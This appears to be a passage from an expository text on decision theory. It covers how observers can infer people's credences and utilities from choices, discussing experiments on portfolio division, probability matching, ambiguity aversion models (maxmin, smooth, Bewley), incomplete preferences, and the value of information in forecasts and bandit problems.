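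The man's purchases fit some utility function over pairs of payoffs. He could not have afforded Tuesday's tickets with Monday's budget, so he never chose one combination over another and then reversed that choice. The purchases also fit state-dependent utility. Echenique and Saito's test for that is weaker, because it only pairs payoffs from the same state, and here Tuesday's payoffs are larger in both states. Even when someone's choices pass the full test, the credence inferred from it may not be their own, because rescaling the utilities in each state would produce another description that fits equally well.

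### How people divide money in experiments

Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, asked 93 students and staff at Berkeley to make 50 such divisions each. Participants clicked a point on a line on a screen to choose how many tokens they wanted in each of two accounts. A computer then picked one account, and only the tokens in that account counted. Participants knew the odds, which were equal for about half the participants and two to one for the rest. The prices varied from round to round, and one round chosen at random determined the payment.

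Choi and colleagues first checked whether each person's choices fitted any utility function. Their score measures how far every budget would have to shrink to remove the contradictions between choices, with 1 meaning there were none. Only nine participants scored below 0.80. Of 25,000 simulated people choosing at random, only 12 scored above 0.90, and the average was 0.60. The large number of choices matters, because about half of the simulated people would have scored above 0.90 if they had made only ten.

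Participants were therefore fairly consistent, but many did not behave like the expected-utility maximiser in the formula. One participant put everything in the cheaper account when the prices were far apart and almost equal amounts in both when they were close. Expected utility can account for either habit alone but not for both together. Choi and colleagues estimated the preferences of 80 people and found that 56 had a "kink" at equal amounts, meaning they kept to a perfectly safe division over a range of prices. The researchers suggest that these people were especially averse to disappointment.

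A kink in people's preferences makes it unreliable to infer their odds from the prices at which they buy equal amounts. For participants with equal odds, the average estimate implies that they would buy equal amounts at any price ratio from about 0.72 to 1.39. An observer who saw only one of those choices could infer a credence anywhere from 42% to 58%, although the person knew the probability was 50%.

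Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran a similar experiment without telling people the odds. They recruited 127 students and an internet panel of American adults, and mainly analysed the 501 panel members who used a desktop or laptop computer. Each of them made 20 divisions between events, such as a simulated share price rising sharply or not. Their choices fitted the following theories.

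| Theory | Share of the panel whose choices fitted exactly |
|---|---|
| Some utility function over payoffs | 44% |
| One credence and one concave utility function | 1.8% |
| A set of credences, judging each division by the worst one | 2.0% |

The results for students were similar. Most people bought less of a ticket when its price rose, as expected utility predicts, but their purchases did not follow prices closely enough to pass. Some of the failures suggest inattention. In two consecutive rounds with the same prices, the second version of an event included every outcome in the first and more, so nobody should have put less money on it. About 40% of the panel did, though the figure falls to 22% if differences of up to five tokens out of 100 are ignored.

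A person can fail the exact test through a single slip, so it is more useful to measure how large the failure is. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) proposes measuring how much a person's beliefs would have to change between purchases for every purchase to be optimal. The odds of rain for the man with the Saturday tickets would have to change by a factor of 2.25, because they must be at least 1.5 on Monday and at most 1/1.5 on Tuesday. The panel's average was about 2.6, which is roughly the change in odds when a credence goes from 50% to 72%. The same number can also describe errors in how people perceive prices, so it doesn't show that their beliefs changed that much.

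Not knowing the odds seems to explain little of this. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people, who each made 50 divisions among three states, two of them with unknown probabilities. Nobody's choices fitted expected utility perfectly, and only 13% of people made choices that perfectly fitted any utility function. For expected utility, 28.6% scored above 0.90 on a measure like the one Choi and colleagues used. Scores were very similar in an otherwise identical experiment where people knew all three probabilities.

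An observer can therefore use the portfolio formula as an approximation for many people, but should collect many choices from each person and check how well the formula fits those choices before trusting the credence inferred from it.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes applying the Echenique–Saito test to language models. A researcher would give the model a role, ask it to divide a budget at various prices, and score the answers without needing to know which ones are correct. The score, which depends on how unequal the payoffs in the offending pairs are, could also serve as a penalty in training. The man's Tuesday payoffs of 70 and 45 would give a penalty of 1 − 45/70, or about 0.36, which would fall to zero as the payoffs became equal.

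Andrews presents no results and notes that nobody appears to have run such a test on a language model. A high score would show only that a model's choices fit some belief and some utility function, and both could be terrible.

### Equal division among funds

People also spread their money and choices in ways that risk aversion doesn't explain. In a study published in 2001, the economists Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler asked University of California employees to divide retirement savings between two funds. The pair varied between employees, and some pairs included a balanced fund that was half stocks and half bonds.

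| Funds offered | Share in stocks if people divide equally | Average share in stocks | γ that an observer would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks and bonds | 50% | 54% | 3.4 |
| Stocks and balanced | 75% | 73% | 2.5 |
| Balanced and bonds | 25% | 35% | 5.3 |

The last column uses a standard formula in which the best share in stocks is their expected extra return divided by γ times the variance of that return. It assumes an extra return of 6% a year with a standard deviation of 18%. An observer would conclude that the third group was twice as averse to risk as the second, even though the main difference between the groups was the list of funds.

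A person who was offered the stock and balanced funds could still have held 54% in stocks by putting 8% of their savings in the stock fund and the rest in the balanced fund. The averages are much closer to what people would have held if they had split their savings equally between the funds they were offered.

Employees may instead be taking the list of funds as advice from someone who knows more than they do. Equal division can also be sensible when nobody can estimate future returns well. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared equal division with 14 more sophisticated methods on seven sets of financial data, and none consistently did better.

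Records of real pension plans also show a weaker effect. In 2006, Gur Huberman and Wei Jiang reported on more than half a million savers, who typically used three or four funds however many the plan offered. The savers tended to divide their money evenly among the funds they picked, but the share they put in stocks depended little on how many of the available funds held stocks. An observer should therefore be more suspicious of an even split when a plan offers few enough funds for people to use them all.

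### Probability matching

In a common laboratory task, a light flashes on the left in 70% of rounds and on the right in 30%, in random order, and participants earn a fixed sum for each correct guess. Many guess left about 70% of the time. Psychologists call this probability matching. It gives a success rate of 0.7 · 0.7 + 0.3 · 0.3, or 58%, whereas always guessing left would give 70%.

When each of ten separate flashes is more likely to appear on the left, guessing right on some of them offers no protection. Those guesses have a lower chance of winning, and losing one round doesn't make winning another more likely. Splitting ten bets between left and right would guarantee some winnings only if they were all on the same flash. With separate flashes, even a very risk-averse person should always guess left.

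One explanation is that people look for patterns. Someone who suspects that the sequence isn't random has a reason to guess the less likely side now and then. In 2008 Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Lael Schooler found that people who matched probabilities in a random sequence were more likely to discover a pattern when a later sequence contained one. Lack of practice or motivation may also contribute. David Shanks, Richard Tunney and John McCarthy reported in 2002 that with large payments, regular feedback and long training, many participants learned to choose the likelier side nearly every time.

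An observer could easily mistake matching for softmax choice. If the light flashes left in 70% of rounds and a correct guess has a utility of 1, guessing left has an advantage of 0.4 in expected utility. A softmax chooser with a reliability parameter α of about 2.1 would then guess left 70% of the time, just as a matcher would. With 60% left flashes, both would guess left about 60% of the time. Their behavior differs clearly only at more extreme odds. With 90% left flashes, the matcher would guess left 90% of the time and the softmax chooser about 84%.

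### Choosing at random on purpose

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people who face the same choice between gambles twice pick the same option about 75–85% of the time. Chen and Liu model the differences as errors caused by, for example, limited attention or changes in mood.

But some people may vary their answers deliberately. To test this, a 2017 study by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva had participants make the same choice between two gambles three times in a row, and told them so in advance. Even so, 71% changed their answer at least once, mostly when neither gamble was clearly better. Participants could also pay a small fee to have a coin flip decide, and 29% did so at least once.

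The 71% figure alone is weak evidence of intention. If errors are independent and two answers agree 80% of the time, three answers will include a change 30% of the time. Over four such questions, 76% of people would change an answer at least once by accident. Better evidence is that people paid for coin flips and that most participants said they had varied their answers on purpose.

Suppose someone chooses between the same two gambles three times, and one round is picked at random for payment. Expected utility theory gives them no reason to vary their choices. Choosing gamble A twice and gamble B once amounts to a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. The expected utility of this mixture lies between those of A and B, so it can't be higher than that of the better gamble. Someone who is exactly indifferent might as well mix, but wouldn't pay for a coin flip to choose between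 them.

Some people may value the mixture itself, a preference that several alternatives to expected utility theory allow. Others may want to avoid blaming themselves for a bad result, or may wrongly believe that mixing makes them safer. In each case, an observer who treats the changes in their choices as noise will underestimate how reliably they choose what they want.

### Hedging against one's own future tastes

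A person can also be unsure what they will want. Suppose a shopper buys food on Sunday for Friday's dinner. There is a 60% chance that he will want fish on Friday and a 40% chance that he will want pasta. The meal he wants will have a utility of 10, and the other a utility of 4.

If he buys only fish, his expected utility is 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 4, or 7.6. If he buys only pasta, it is 6.4. If he buys both and decides on Friday, it is 10. He would therefore give up to 2.4 units of utility to keep both options open. He will have a clear preference on Friday, although an observer who sees him buy both and throw one away may think he is careless or indifferent.

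In 1979 the economist David Kreps showed when an observer can describe someone in this way. Kreps considered preferences among menus, which are sets of options that a person will choose from later. One condition is that adding an option never makes a menu worse. The other is that if some extra options don't improve a menu, they don't improve a larger menu that contains it. If a person's preferences among menus meet both conditions, they behave as if they were unsure of their future tastes and valued each menu by the best option they would find in it:

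value of a menu = sum over possible tastes of (probability of the taste) · (utility of the best option for that taste)

The separate probabilities remain unknown because the rescaling problem applies here too, with the person's own tastes as the states. The shopper's purchases can show that he thinks he might want pasta, but not how likely he thinks that is.

Uncertainty about future tastes may also lead people to choose too much variety. In a 1990 study by Itamar Simonson, students picked snacks to eat at three weekly class meetings. When they chose all three snacks in advance, 64% picked three different ones, compared with only 9% when they chose each snack on the day. Simonson suggested that students who chose in advance were unsure what they would want and used variety as an easy way to reduce the risk.

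Whether variety reduces this risk depends on how tastes change. Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance of wanting crisps, 25% of wanting chocolate and 25% of wanting nuts. If one unknown taste will last all three weeks, taking one of each guarantees exactly one good match, while taking crisps every week gives a 50% chance of none. But if the student's taste changes at random each week, taking one of each gives an average of 1 good match and a 28% chance of none, compared with 1.5 and 12.5% for taking crisps every week. A student who takes one of each in this second case is making the same mistake as someone who matches probabilities.

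Daniel Read and George Loewenstein argued in 1995 that people who choose three weeks of snacks in advance overestimate how quickly they will tire of a snack, partly because they think of the three weeks as a single occasion. They also observed that, at Halloween, every child who took two sweets at one house chose two different kinds, but only 48% did so when they took one sweet at each of two neighbouring houses. A varied selection is therefore weak evidence that people like each item in it, because the variety may reflect what they predict about their tastes or how they grouped the choices.

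### Hedging with a forecast

Asking people for their credences can give them a new way to hedge, because researchers often pay participants more for accurate forecasts. For instance, someone who states a probability r of rain might receive €10 · (1 − (1 − r)²) if it rains and €10 · (1 − r²) if it doesn't. Under this formula, a person who cares only about average earnings does best by stating their true credence.

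Suppose a participant with a credence of 70% in rain also holds a bet that pays €10 if it rains. The participant has a γ of 1 and considers only the money from the experiment.

| Stated probability of rain | Total earnings if it rains | Total earnings if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | €19.10 | €5.10 |
| 50% | €17.50 | €7.50 |

The best answer for this participant is exactly 50%. Lowering the forecast to that level costs €1.60 if it rains, when the bet pays, and adds €2.40 if it stays dry, when the bet doesn't. An observer who took the answer as the participant's true belief would think they had bet on rain without expecting it, and might look for another reason for the bet.

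In 2010, Mariana Blanco and three co-authors tested whether participants use their forecasts to hedge their decisions. They paid some participants for both their decisions and their forecasts, and others for only one of the two, chosen at random. Paying for only one removes the hedge, because a forecast can't make up for a bad decision if the two are never paid together. They found little sign of hedging unless the opportunity was very prominent. When it was, and the incentive was strong, many participants hedged, and some changed their own decisions because they expected others to hedge.

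Random payment doesn't remove every distortion. Even without a bet to hedge, the participant in the example would state about 62%, because a less extreme forecast makes the payment for accuracy less risky. Researchers can correct this by letting accuracy raise the chance of winning a fixed prize, a method that Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui tested in 2013. The only outcomes are then winning and not winning, so an expected-utility maximiser wants the highest chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk, and gets it by stating 70%. Random payment can also give people who dislike unknown odds a new way to hedge across tasks. Dembo and colleagues cite an experiment in which random payment roughly halved measured ambiguity aversion, although they think this problem matters much less when people make many different divisions one after another.

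## People who hold several possible beliefs

People can be unsure of a probability as well as of what will happen. Suppose a man takes a coin from a bag of two trick coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. He can't tell which coin he has and thinks the two are equally likely. His belief is weighted because he gives a probability to each possible chance of heads. A woman with a different coin knows only that its chance of heads is between 20% and 80% and has no view about which values are more likely, so she has an unweighted set of credences.

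### What an average leaves out

If the man maximises expected utility and makes a single choice, his weighted belief works exactly like a credence of 50%. Let an act have utility a if the coin lands heads and b if it lands tails. Its expected utility is

½ · (0.2a + 0.8b) + ½ · (0.8a + 0.2b) = 0.5a + 0.5b

An observer therefore can't tell from this choice whether he has a trick coin or one he knows to be fair. (An observer who is unsure which of two credences someone has still shouldn't average them, because that person acts on only one.)

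His average credence doesn't show how much he could learn. Suppose he may bet on either heads or tails, and will win or lose 1 unit of utility. At a credence of 50%, both bets have an expected utility of 0. If someone tells him which coin he has, he will bet on its more likely side, with an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. This is true of both coins, so he can expect to gain 0.6 from the information. Someone who is sure that a coin is fair also has a credence of 50%, but expects to gain nothing from being told its bias.

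Bets on more than one toss also reveal the difference. The man thinks the probability that two tosses will match is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while the owner of a fair coin thinks it is 50%. If the first toss lands heads, the man raises his credence in heads on the second to 68%, while the owner of the fair coin stays at 50%.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices that no single credence can explain, even an average of several. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a version with two urns, each containing 100 red or black balls. Urn A has 50 of each colour, and the mix in urn B is unknown. A person can win $100 by correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but would rather bet on urn A.

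If someone would rather bet on black from urn A than on black from urn B, their credence in black from urn B must be below 50%. If they would also rather bet on red from urn A than on red from urn B, their credence in red from urn B must be below 50% too. But the ball must be either black or red, so the two credences should add up to 100%.

State-dependent utility can't explain why someone would prefer a bet on urn A to both bets on urn B. Suppose $100 is worth more to the person when the ball from urn B is red. A bet on urn A is equally likely to win whatever comes out of urn B, so its expected utility is the average of the expected utilities of the two bets on urn B, and can't be higher than both.

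Ellsberg's other well-known example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that both bets also win on yellow. Under the sure-thing principle in Savage's theory, an outcome shared by two acts should not affect which is better. People who violate this principle here are choosing the bets whose chances they know, one-third for red and two-thirds for "black or yellow".

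### Three explanations of a refusal

Suppose the woman refuses a bet that would gain her 1 unit of utility on heads and lose her 1 unit on tails. She then refuses the opposite bet. An expected-utility maximiser would want one of these bets, or would be indifferent to both if their credence in heads was exactly 50%. Economists have proposed several models that allow her to refuse both.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's model is maxmin expected utility, in which a person judges each act by the least favourable credence in their set:

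value of an act = lowest expected utility of the act under any credence in the set

For a bet on heads, the least favourable credence in heads is 20%, so the bet's expected value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. For a bet on tails, it is 80%, which also gives −0.6. Not betting has a value of 0, so she refuses both. An observer who uses this model will conclude that she is pessimistic about whatever she considers doing.

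Such a person can therefore seem to have different credences in different decisions. Suppose a walker's credences in rain range from 10% to 40%, and getting wet is three times as bad as carrying an umbrella. The worst case for leaving the umbrella at home is a 40% chance of rain, so the walker takes the umbrella. Someone with a single credence in rain would take it only if that credence was at least 33%. But if the walker can win the same prize by betting on rain or by entering a lottery with a 20% chance of winning, the worst case for the bet is a 10% chance of rain. The walker chooses the lottery, as if their credence in rain was below 20%.

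The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005) introduced in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, starts from weighted beliefs but does not simply average them:

value of an act = μ(p₁) · φ(EU under p₁) + μ(p₂) · φ(EU under p₂) + …

Here μ(p₁) is the weight the person gives to credence p₁, and φ is an increasing function of expected utility. If φ is a straight line, the person chooses as if they had averaged their beliefs. If each extra unit of expected utility raises φ by less than the one before, they dislike acts whose expected utility depends heavily on which credence is right.

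One such function is φ(x) = −e^(−cx), where c measures how strongly the woman dislikes ambiguity. Suppose she gives equal weight to a 20% and an 80% chance of heads. Either bet has an expected utility of −0.6 or 0.6, depending on which chance is right. If c is 1, she dislikes the bet as much as a certain loss of 0.17. If c is 5, the equivalent loss is 0.46, and as c grows without limit, it approaches 0.6, the maxmin figure. An observer who uses this model will conclude from her refusal that she dislikes ambiguity.

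In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, Bewley (2002) suggests that someone who refuses a bet on heads may have no preference between betting and not betting. In his model, people prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every credence in their set. If her set includes both an 80% and a 20% chance of heads, betting is better than not betting under the first and worse under the second, so she can't rank the two. Bewley also assumes inertia, which means that people keep what they have unless they prefer the alternative, so she refuses the bet.

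### Choices that tell the models apart

An observer learns more about which model is right by changing what the woman already has than by offering her better odds, which would not always distinguish the models. If losing still costs 1, both the maxmin and the incomplete-preference models predict that she will refuse until she can win more than 4, because a bet that pays 4 breaks even with a 20% chance of success.

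| Offer | Maxmin | Smooth model, c = 1 | Incomplete preference with inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| An even bet on heads or on tails | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| A bet that costs 1 if she loses | Accepts if she can win more than 4 | Accepts if she can win more than about 1.5 | Accepts if she can win more than 4 |
| She has the bet on heads and can cancel it | Cancels | Cancels | Keeps it |
| She has the bet on heads and can exchange it for the bet on tails plus a sure 0.1 | Exchanges | Exchanges | Keeps it |
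| She has the bet on heads and can add the bet on tails | Pays up to 0.6 to add it | Pays up to 0.17 to add it | Does not add it |

The exchange in the fourth row tests for indifference. Someone who is exactly indifferent between heads and tails will switch bets for any payment, however small. If the woman's preferences are incomplete, she will keep whichever bet she starts with until the payment is above 1.2, because switching is then better under every credence from 20% to 80%.

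The last row shows the value of combining bets. Together, the bets on heads and tails always pay 0, so the coin's chance of heads no longer matters. A maxmin chooser who would refuse the bet on tails by itself will pay for it once she has the bet on heads. Expected utility theory cannot account for this when the stakes are in units of utility, because if each bet were worth −0.6 to her, the two together would be worth −1.2.

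Risk aversion over money can look like ambiguity aversion. A risk-averse person who is sure a coin is fair may also refuse a €10 bet on either side, and may pay to cancel out a bet they already have. The observer therefore needs to offer the same bets on a coin the person knows is fair. Only the difference between the two sets of answers is evidence of ambiguity aversion.

Even when maxmin fits, the set of credences may reflect more than the person's beliefs. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that a larger set can mean that the person has less information, dislikes ambiguity more, or both. Dembo and colleagues show the problem in a more general model, α-maxmin, in which people give some weight to the best case as well as the worst. The woman's choices fit someone who thinks the chance of heads is between 20% and 80% and considers only the worst case. They fit equally well someone who thinks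 the chance could be anything from 0% to 100% and gives 80% of the weight to the worst case and 20% to the best.

With the smooth model, an observer can separate beliefs from attitudes if they also see bets on which credence is right. For example, if two experts give a business different chances of success, an investor might bet on which expert is better informed. Without such bets, the observer has to infer the weights, the function φ and the utilities together from the same choices.

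### Halevy's four urns

The models also make different predictions when a person must combine two stages to calculate the odds. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, tested this with four urns, each containing ten red or black balls. Participants chose which colour to bet on in each urn, so they had no reason to worry that the experimenter had stacked it against them. They then stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In the first experiment, 104 people could win 2 Canadian dollars from each urn, and in the second, 38 people could win 20.

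| Urn | Contents | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 red and 5 black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 3 | 0 to 10 red, each number equally likely | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| 4 | All red or all black, equally likely | $0.95 | $7.74 |

A single ball from urn 1, 3 or 4 has a 50% chance of being red. In the standard version of maxmin, people follow expected utility theory when the odds are known, so they should put the same price on these three urns and a lower price on urn 2.

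Only one of the 142 participants gave urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price but urn 2 a different one. Another 22 gave all four urns the same price. Of the other 119, only 6 gave urns 1 and 2 the same price. So almost everyone who priced the unknown urn differently from urn 1 also priced some of the urns with known odds differently from one another.

Halevy classified 25 people as expected-utility maximisers. Another 58 gave prices that moved steadily in one direction from urn 1 to urn 3 to urn 4, usually downwards. This fits the smooth model if people dislike a wide spread of possible compositions even when they know how likely each one is. A further 58 gave urns 1 and 4 about the same price but urn 3 a different one. This fits a theory by Uzi Segal in which people value the two stages separately and distort the probabilities at each. These counts are approximate, because 47 people fitted no theory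 exactly and Halevy assigned each to the closest one.

Most of these participants also marked down bets with known odds, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. Difficulty may be part of the explanation, as in the lottery experiments where people undervalued or overvalued payments that involved no risk. Average prices fall as the urns become harder to think about, though Halevy notes that many individuals ranked the urns in a different order.

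### Evidence since 2007

Later experiments found a weaker connection between how people treat ambiguity and how they treat two-stage odds. In *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity* (2011), most people who were neutral about ambiguity still valued two-stage odds differently from the equivalent simple odds. Almost a quarter of those who handled two-stage odds correctly were not neutral about ambiguity, and everyone in that quarter was among the more mathematically skilled participants. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016) reports that most students and policy makers handled known two-stage odds correctly if the numbers were simple enough. Their attitudes to ambiguity were more closely related to how they treated two-stage problems in which one stage was a matter of opinion. This suggests that some people dislike ambiguity for reasons other than trouble with the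 arithmetic.

Ambiguity aversion is common but not universal. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) cites a review of 40 experiments with Ellsberg's urns in which slightly more than half of participants showed it. In the paper's own experiments, participants reported how strongly they disbelieved various statements about the urn, and only 6.4% showed ambiguity aversion. But a person can find red and black equally believable and still avoid betting on either, so the low figure doesn't show that these participants would bet differently from those in the review.

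Dembo and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence about choices. They analysed an experiment in which people could buy three tickets. One had a known one-third chance of paying. The other two had a combined chance of two-thirds, divided between them in an unknown way, so people could avoid ambiguity by buying equal amounts of both.

The table shows how many people's choices came close to fitting each theory, with a score above 0.90 out of 1.

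| Theory | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal credences | 28.6% |
| α-maxmin | 39.6% |
| Any sensible utility function that treats all three tickets alike | 44.8% |
| Any sensible utility function that treats the two uncertain tickets alike | 68.2% |

The last theory includes the maxmin and smooth models as special cases. It is so flexible that it would fit more people even if nobody disliked ambiguity. Dembo and colleagues therefore also simulated people who treated all three tickets alike but made random errors. The extra flexibility improved the fit more for the real participants than for the simulated ones, which is good evidence that some of the real participants were avoiding ambiguity.

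The aversion was mild, however. In the α-maxmin model, α is the weight on the worse of the two uncertain outcomes, and 0.5 means that the person is neutral. The best-fitting value was usually between 0.45 and 0.6, and almost always below 0.65. A value of 0.55 describes someone who considers only the worst case but whose credence in each uncertain ticket ranges only from 30% to 37%. People also differed, as α-maxmin fitted 43% of participants better than the theory that treats all three tickets alike, and 45% of them worse. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth model separately, because too many of its parts are unobserved.

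### A preference or a mistake?

An observer who wants to help someone must decide whether to respect their ambiguity aversion or correct it. Howard Raiffa gave one argument for correcting it in 1961. A person can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on, which gives exactly a 50% chance of winning whatever is in urn B. Urn A offers the same chance, so paying extra for it seems pointless. But once the coin has landed, the person again has a bet with an unknown chance of winning. Raiffa's argument therefore works for someone who judges the whole plan in advance, but may not persuade someone who judges the bet they end up with.

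Another possibility is that people apply a sensible rule in the wrong situation, an idea Halevy developed with Vincent Feltkamp. Suppose a person must bet on the same colour for two balls, replacing the first before drawing the second. With urn 1, the person has a 25% chance of winning both bets, a 50% chance of winning one and a 25% chance of winning neither. With urn 4, the person either wins both or loses both. A risk-averse person should prefer urn 1, and has a similar reason to avoid an urn with unknown contents. People who learn from repeated risks to avoid such urns may keep avoiding them when only one ball is drawn, even though the rule no longer helps them.

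Bewley sees no reason why a rational person must be able to rank every pair of acts when the probabilities are unknown. If one person gives rain a credence of 40% and another gives it 60%, expected utility theory implies that both should welcome a small even bet against each other. Yet people who disagree about the future rarely bet on it. If one person's credences instead range from 20% to 60% and the other's from 40% to 80%, no bet between them will appeal to both.

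Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, distinguish two standards of rationality. A choice is objectively rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. By the second standard, whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake depends partly on how people respond to arguments against it.

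They also prove that maxmin choices can come from incomplete preferences. Suppose a person ranks acts by Bewley's rule but has to choose, and takes an option with a sure outcome unless there is a conclusive case that the uncertain one is at least as good. If their choices are also consistent with one another, they will exactly match a maxmin chooser's. An observer who sees maxmin behaviour therefore can't be sure that the person is pessimistic, because they may just be cautious when they have no preference. Nehring (2016) objects more generally that a formula which fits someone's choices redescribes their behaviour without explaining it.

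Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, found that participants had not fully understood the problem, so their first choices did not reflect preferences alone. But further clarification moved their choices towards what models of ambiguity aversion predict. An observer should therefore explain the problem before treating a refusal as a preference, but shouldn't assume that people who understand it will stop avoiding ambiguity.

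### When tastes are imprecise too

People may also be unable to choose because they don't know how much they want something. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes indecisiveness in beliefs, where a person has one utility function and several credences, from indecisiveness in tastes, where a person has one credence and several utility functions.

Uncertainty about the chance of an outcome can look the same as uncertainty about how bad it would be. Suppose a walker is certain that getting wet is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella, but has credences in rain from 12% to 30%. Leaving the umbrella at home is between 0.6 and 1.5 times as bad in expectation as carrying it, so the walker has no settled preference. A second walker has a definite credence of 30% but can't say whether getting wet is twice or five times as bad as carrying an umbrella,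 which gives the same range.

To tell the two walkers apart, an observer could offer each a choice between a prize if it rains and the same prize if they win a lottery with a known chance of winning. Because the prize is the same, the choice doesn't depend on how much they mind getting wet. The first walker will be undecided if the lottery's chance is between 12% and 30%, while the second will choose the lottery whenever its chance is above 30%. The observer could also tell both walkers the exact chance of rain, after which the first could decide about the umbrella but the second still could not.

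Experiments suggest that incomplete preferences are fairly common, but their results point to different causes. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, found that about half of their participants made choices that contradicted models such as maxmin that combine complete preferences with a standard rule about mixing in guaranteed outcomes. In a second experiment, about half behaved consistently with a version of Bewley's model. Mistakes and distorted probabilities could not explain this pattern, which suggests that imprecise beliefs were the cause.

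*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* instead points to imprecise tastes as the reason people cannot rank some options. The researchers used participants' rankings of lotteries to predict their choices in other questions, then paid them according to those predictions. This gave participants a reason to say when they could not rank two lotteries. About 40% said this at least occasionally. Participants were about as likely to say it whether their beliefs were precise or imprecise, and even when they knew the odds.

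The contradictions that Dembo and colleagues found may also have little to do with unknown odds. The typical participant made four pairs of directly contradictory choices, and so did the typical participant who knew all the probabilities. Dembo and colleagues interpret these contradictions as signs of incomplete preferences, although careless choices could also produce them. If the cause is imprecise tastes, better information about the odds will not make people's choices consistent. In that case, an observer who explains every hesitation by a set of credences will overstate how unsure people are about the world.

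## Actions taken to gather information

People who are unsure can often find out more before they choose. A woman who can't decide whether to take an umbrella may look up the forecast, and a diner may try an unfamiliar restaurant to see what it is like. An observer who treats these actions as ordinary choices will misread what the person wants, since the woman may not enjoy reading forecasts and the diner may have expected a slightly worse meal than usual.

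### The value of a forecast

The value of information is how much a person's expected utility rises if they can learn something before choosing:

value of information = P(m₁) · (best expected utility after m₁) + P(m₂) · (best expected utility after m₂) + … − (best expected utility with no message)

Here m₁, m₂ and so on are the messages the person might receive, and P(m₁) is their credence that they will receive m₁.

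Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30% chance of rain. She loses 1 unit of utility if she carries an umbrella and 5 if she gets wet. Without a forecast she carries the umbrella, because her expected loss without it would be 0.3 · 5 = 1.5, which is more than 1. With a perfect forecast she would carry it only if rain was coming, and her expected loss would fall from 1 to 0.3. The forecast is therefore worth 0.7 units of utility to her.

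A less reliable forecast is worth less. If it predicts rain on 80% of wet days and 10% of dry days, its value is 0.39. If it predicts rain on 60% of wet days and 40% of dry days, its value is zero, because she would take the umbrella whatever it predicted. A prediction of dry weather would lower her credence in rain only to 22%, and she takes the umbrella whenever her credence is above 20%.

Free information never has negative value for an expected-utility maximiser, who can always ignore it. But checking a forecast usually takes some effort, so an observer can learn from whether the woman bothers to do it. The table assumes that the forecast is perfect and that checking it is half as bad as carrying an umbrella.

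| Dislike of getting wet, relative to carrying (w/k) | Credences in rain at which she would check |
|---|---|
| 2 | Exactly 50% |
| 3 | 25% to 50% |
| 5 | 12.5% to 50% |
| 10 | 5.6% to 50% |

If she checks, she must mind getting wet at least twice as much as carrying the umbrella, and her credence in rain is at most 50%. The 50% limit doesn't depend on how much she minds getting wet, because at a credence of 50% or more she would take the umbrella anyway, and the forecast could only save her from carrying it needlessly.

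Her behaviour is harder to interpret if she doesn't check. She may hardly mind rain, or she may hate it and be so sure it will rain that she has already picked up her umbrella.

### Trying something to find out

Sometimes the only way to learn about an option is to choose it. For example, a gambler might have two plays left and a choice of two slot machines. Machine A has a known 52% chance of giving 1 unit of utility. Machine B offers the same reward, but the gambler has never tried it and considers every chance of winning from 0% to 100% equally likely. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for slot machines.

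The gambler's credence that B will pay on the first play is 50%. If it pays, the credence that it will pay again rises to 2/3, so the gambler should stay with B. If it doesn't, the credence falls to 1/3, and the gambler should switch to A. Trying B first therefore has a total expected utility of

0.5 + 0.5 · 0.667 + 0.5 · 0.52 = 1.093

Playing A twice is worth 1.04. The gambler should start with B, although A is more likely to pay on the first play.

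An observer who ignores learning sees the gambler choose a 50% chance of winning over a 52% chance. The obvious explanation is that the gambler values a win on machine B at least 4% more than a win on A. This observer would predict that a gambler with only one play left would also choose B, but that gambler would choose A.

The next table gives the highest known chance on A at which the gambler would still try B first.

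| Plays left | Highest chance on A at which the gambler tries B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 55.6% |
| 3 | 59.1% |
| 4 | 61.6% |

The gambler accepts a worse chance of winning the next play in return for information, and gives up less for it as the plays run out. But someone who liked B for its flashing lights would still prefer it on the last play.

The observer can account for learning by applying softmax choice to the total expected utility of the remaining plays. With a reliability parameter α of 10, this gives a 63% chance that the gambler tries B first, compared with 45% if the observer considers only the chances on the next play. The gambler has no reason to seek information on the last play, so the choice then depends only on the expected utility of that play. But by then the gambler's credences depend on earlier wins and losses, which the observer may not have seen.

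### How people explore

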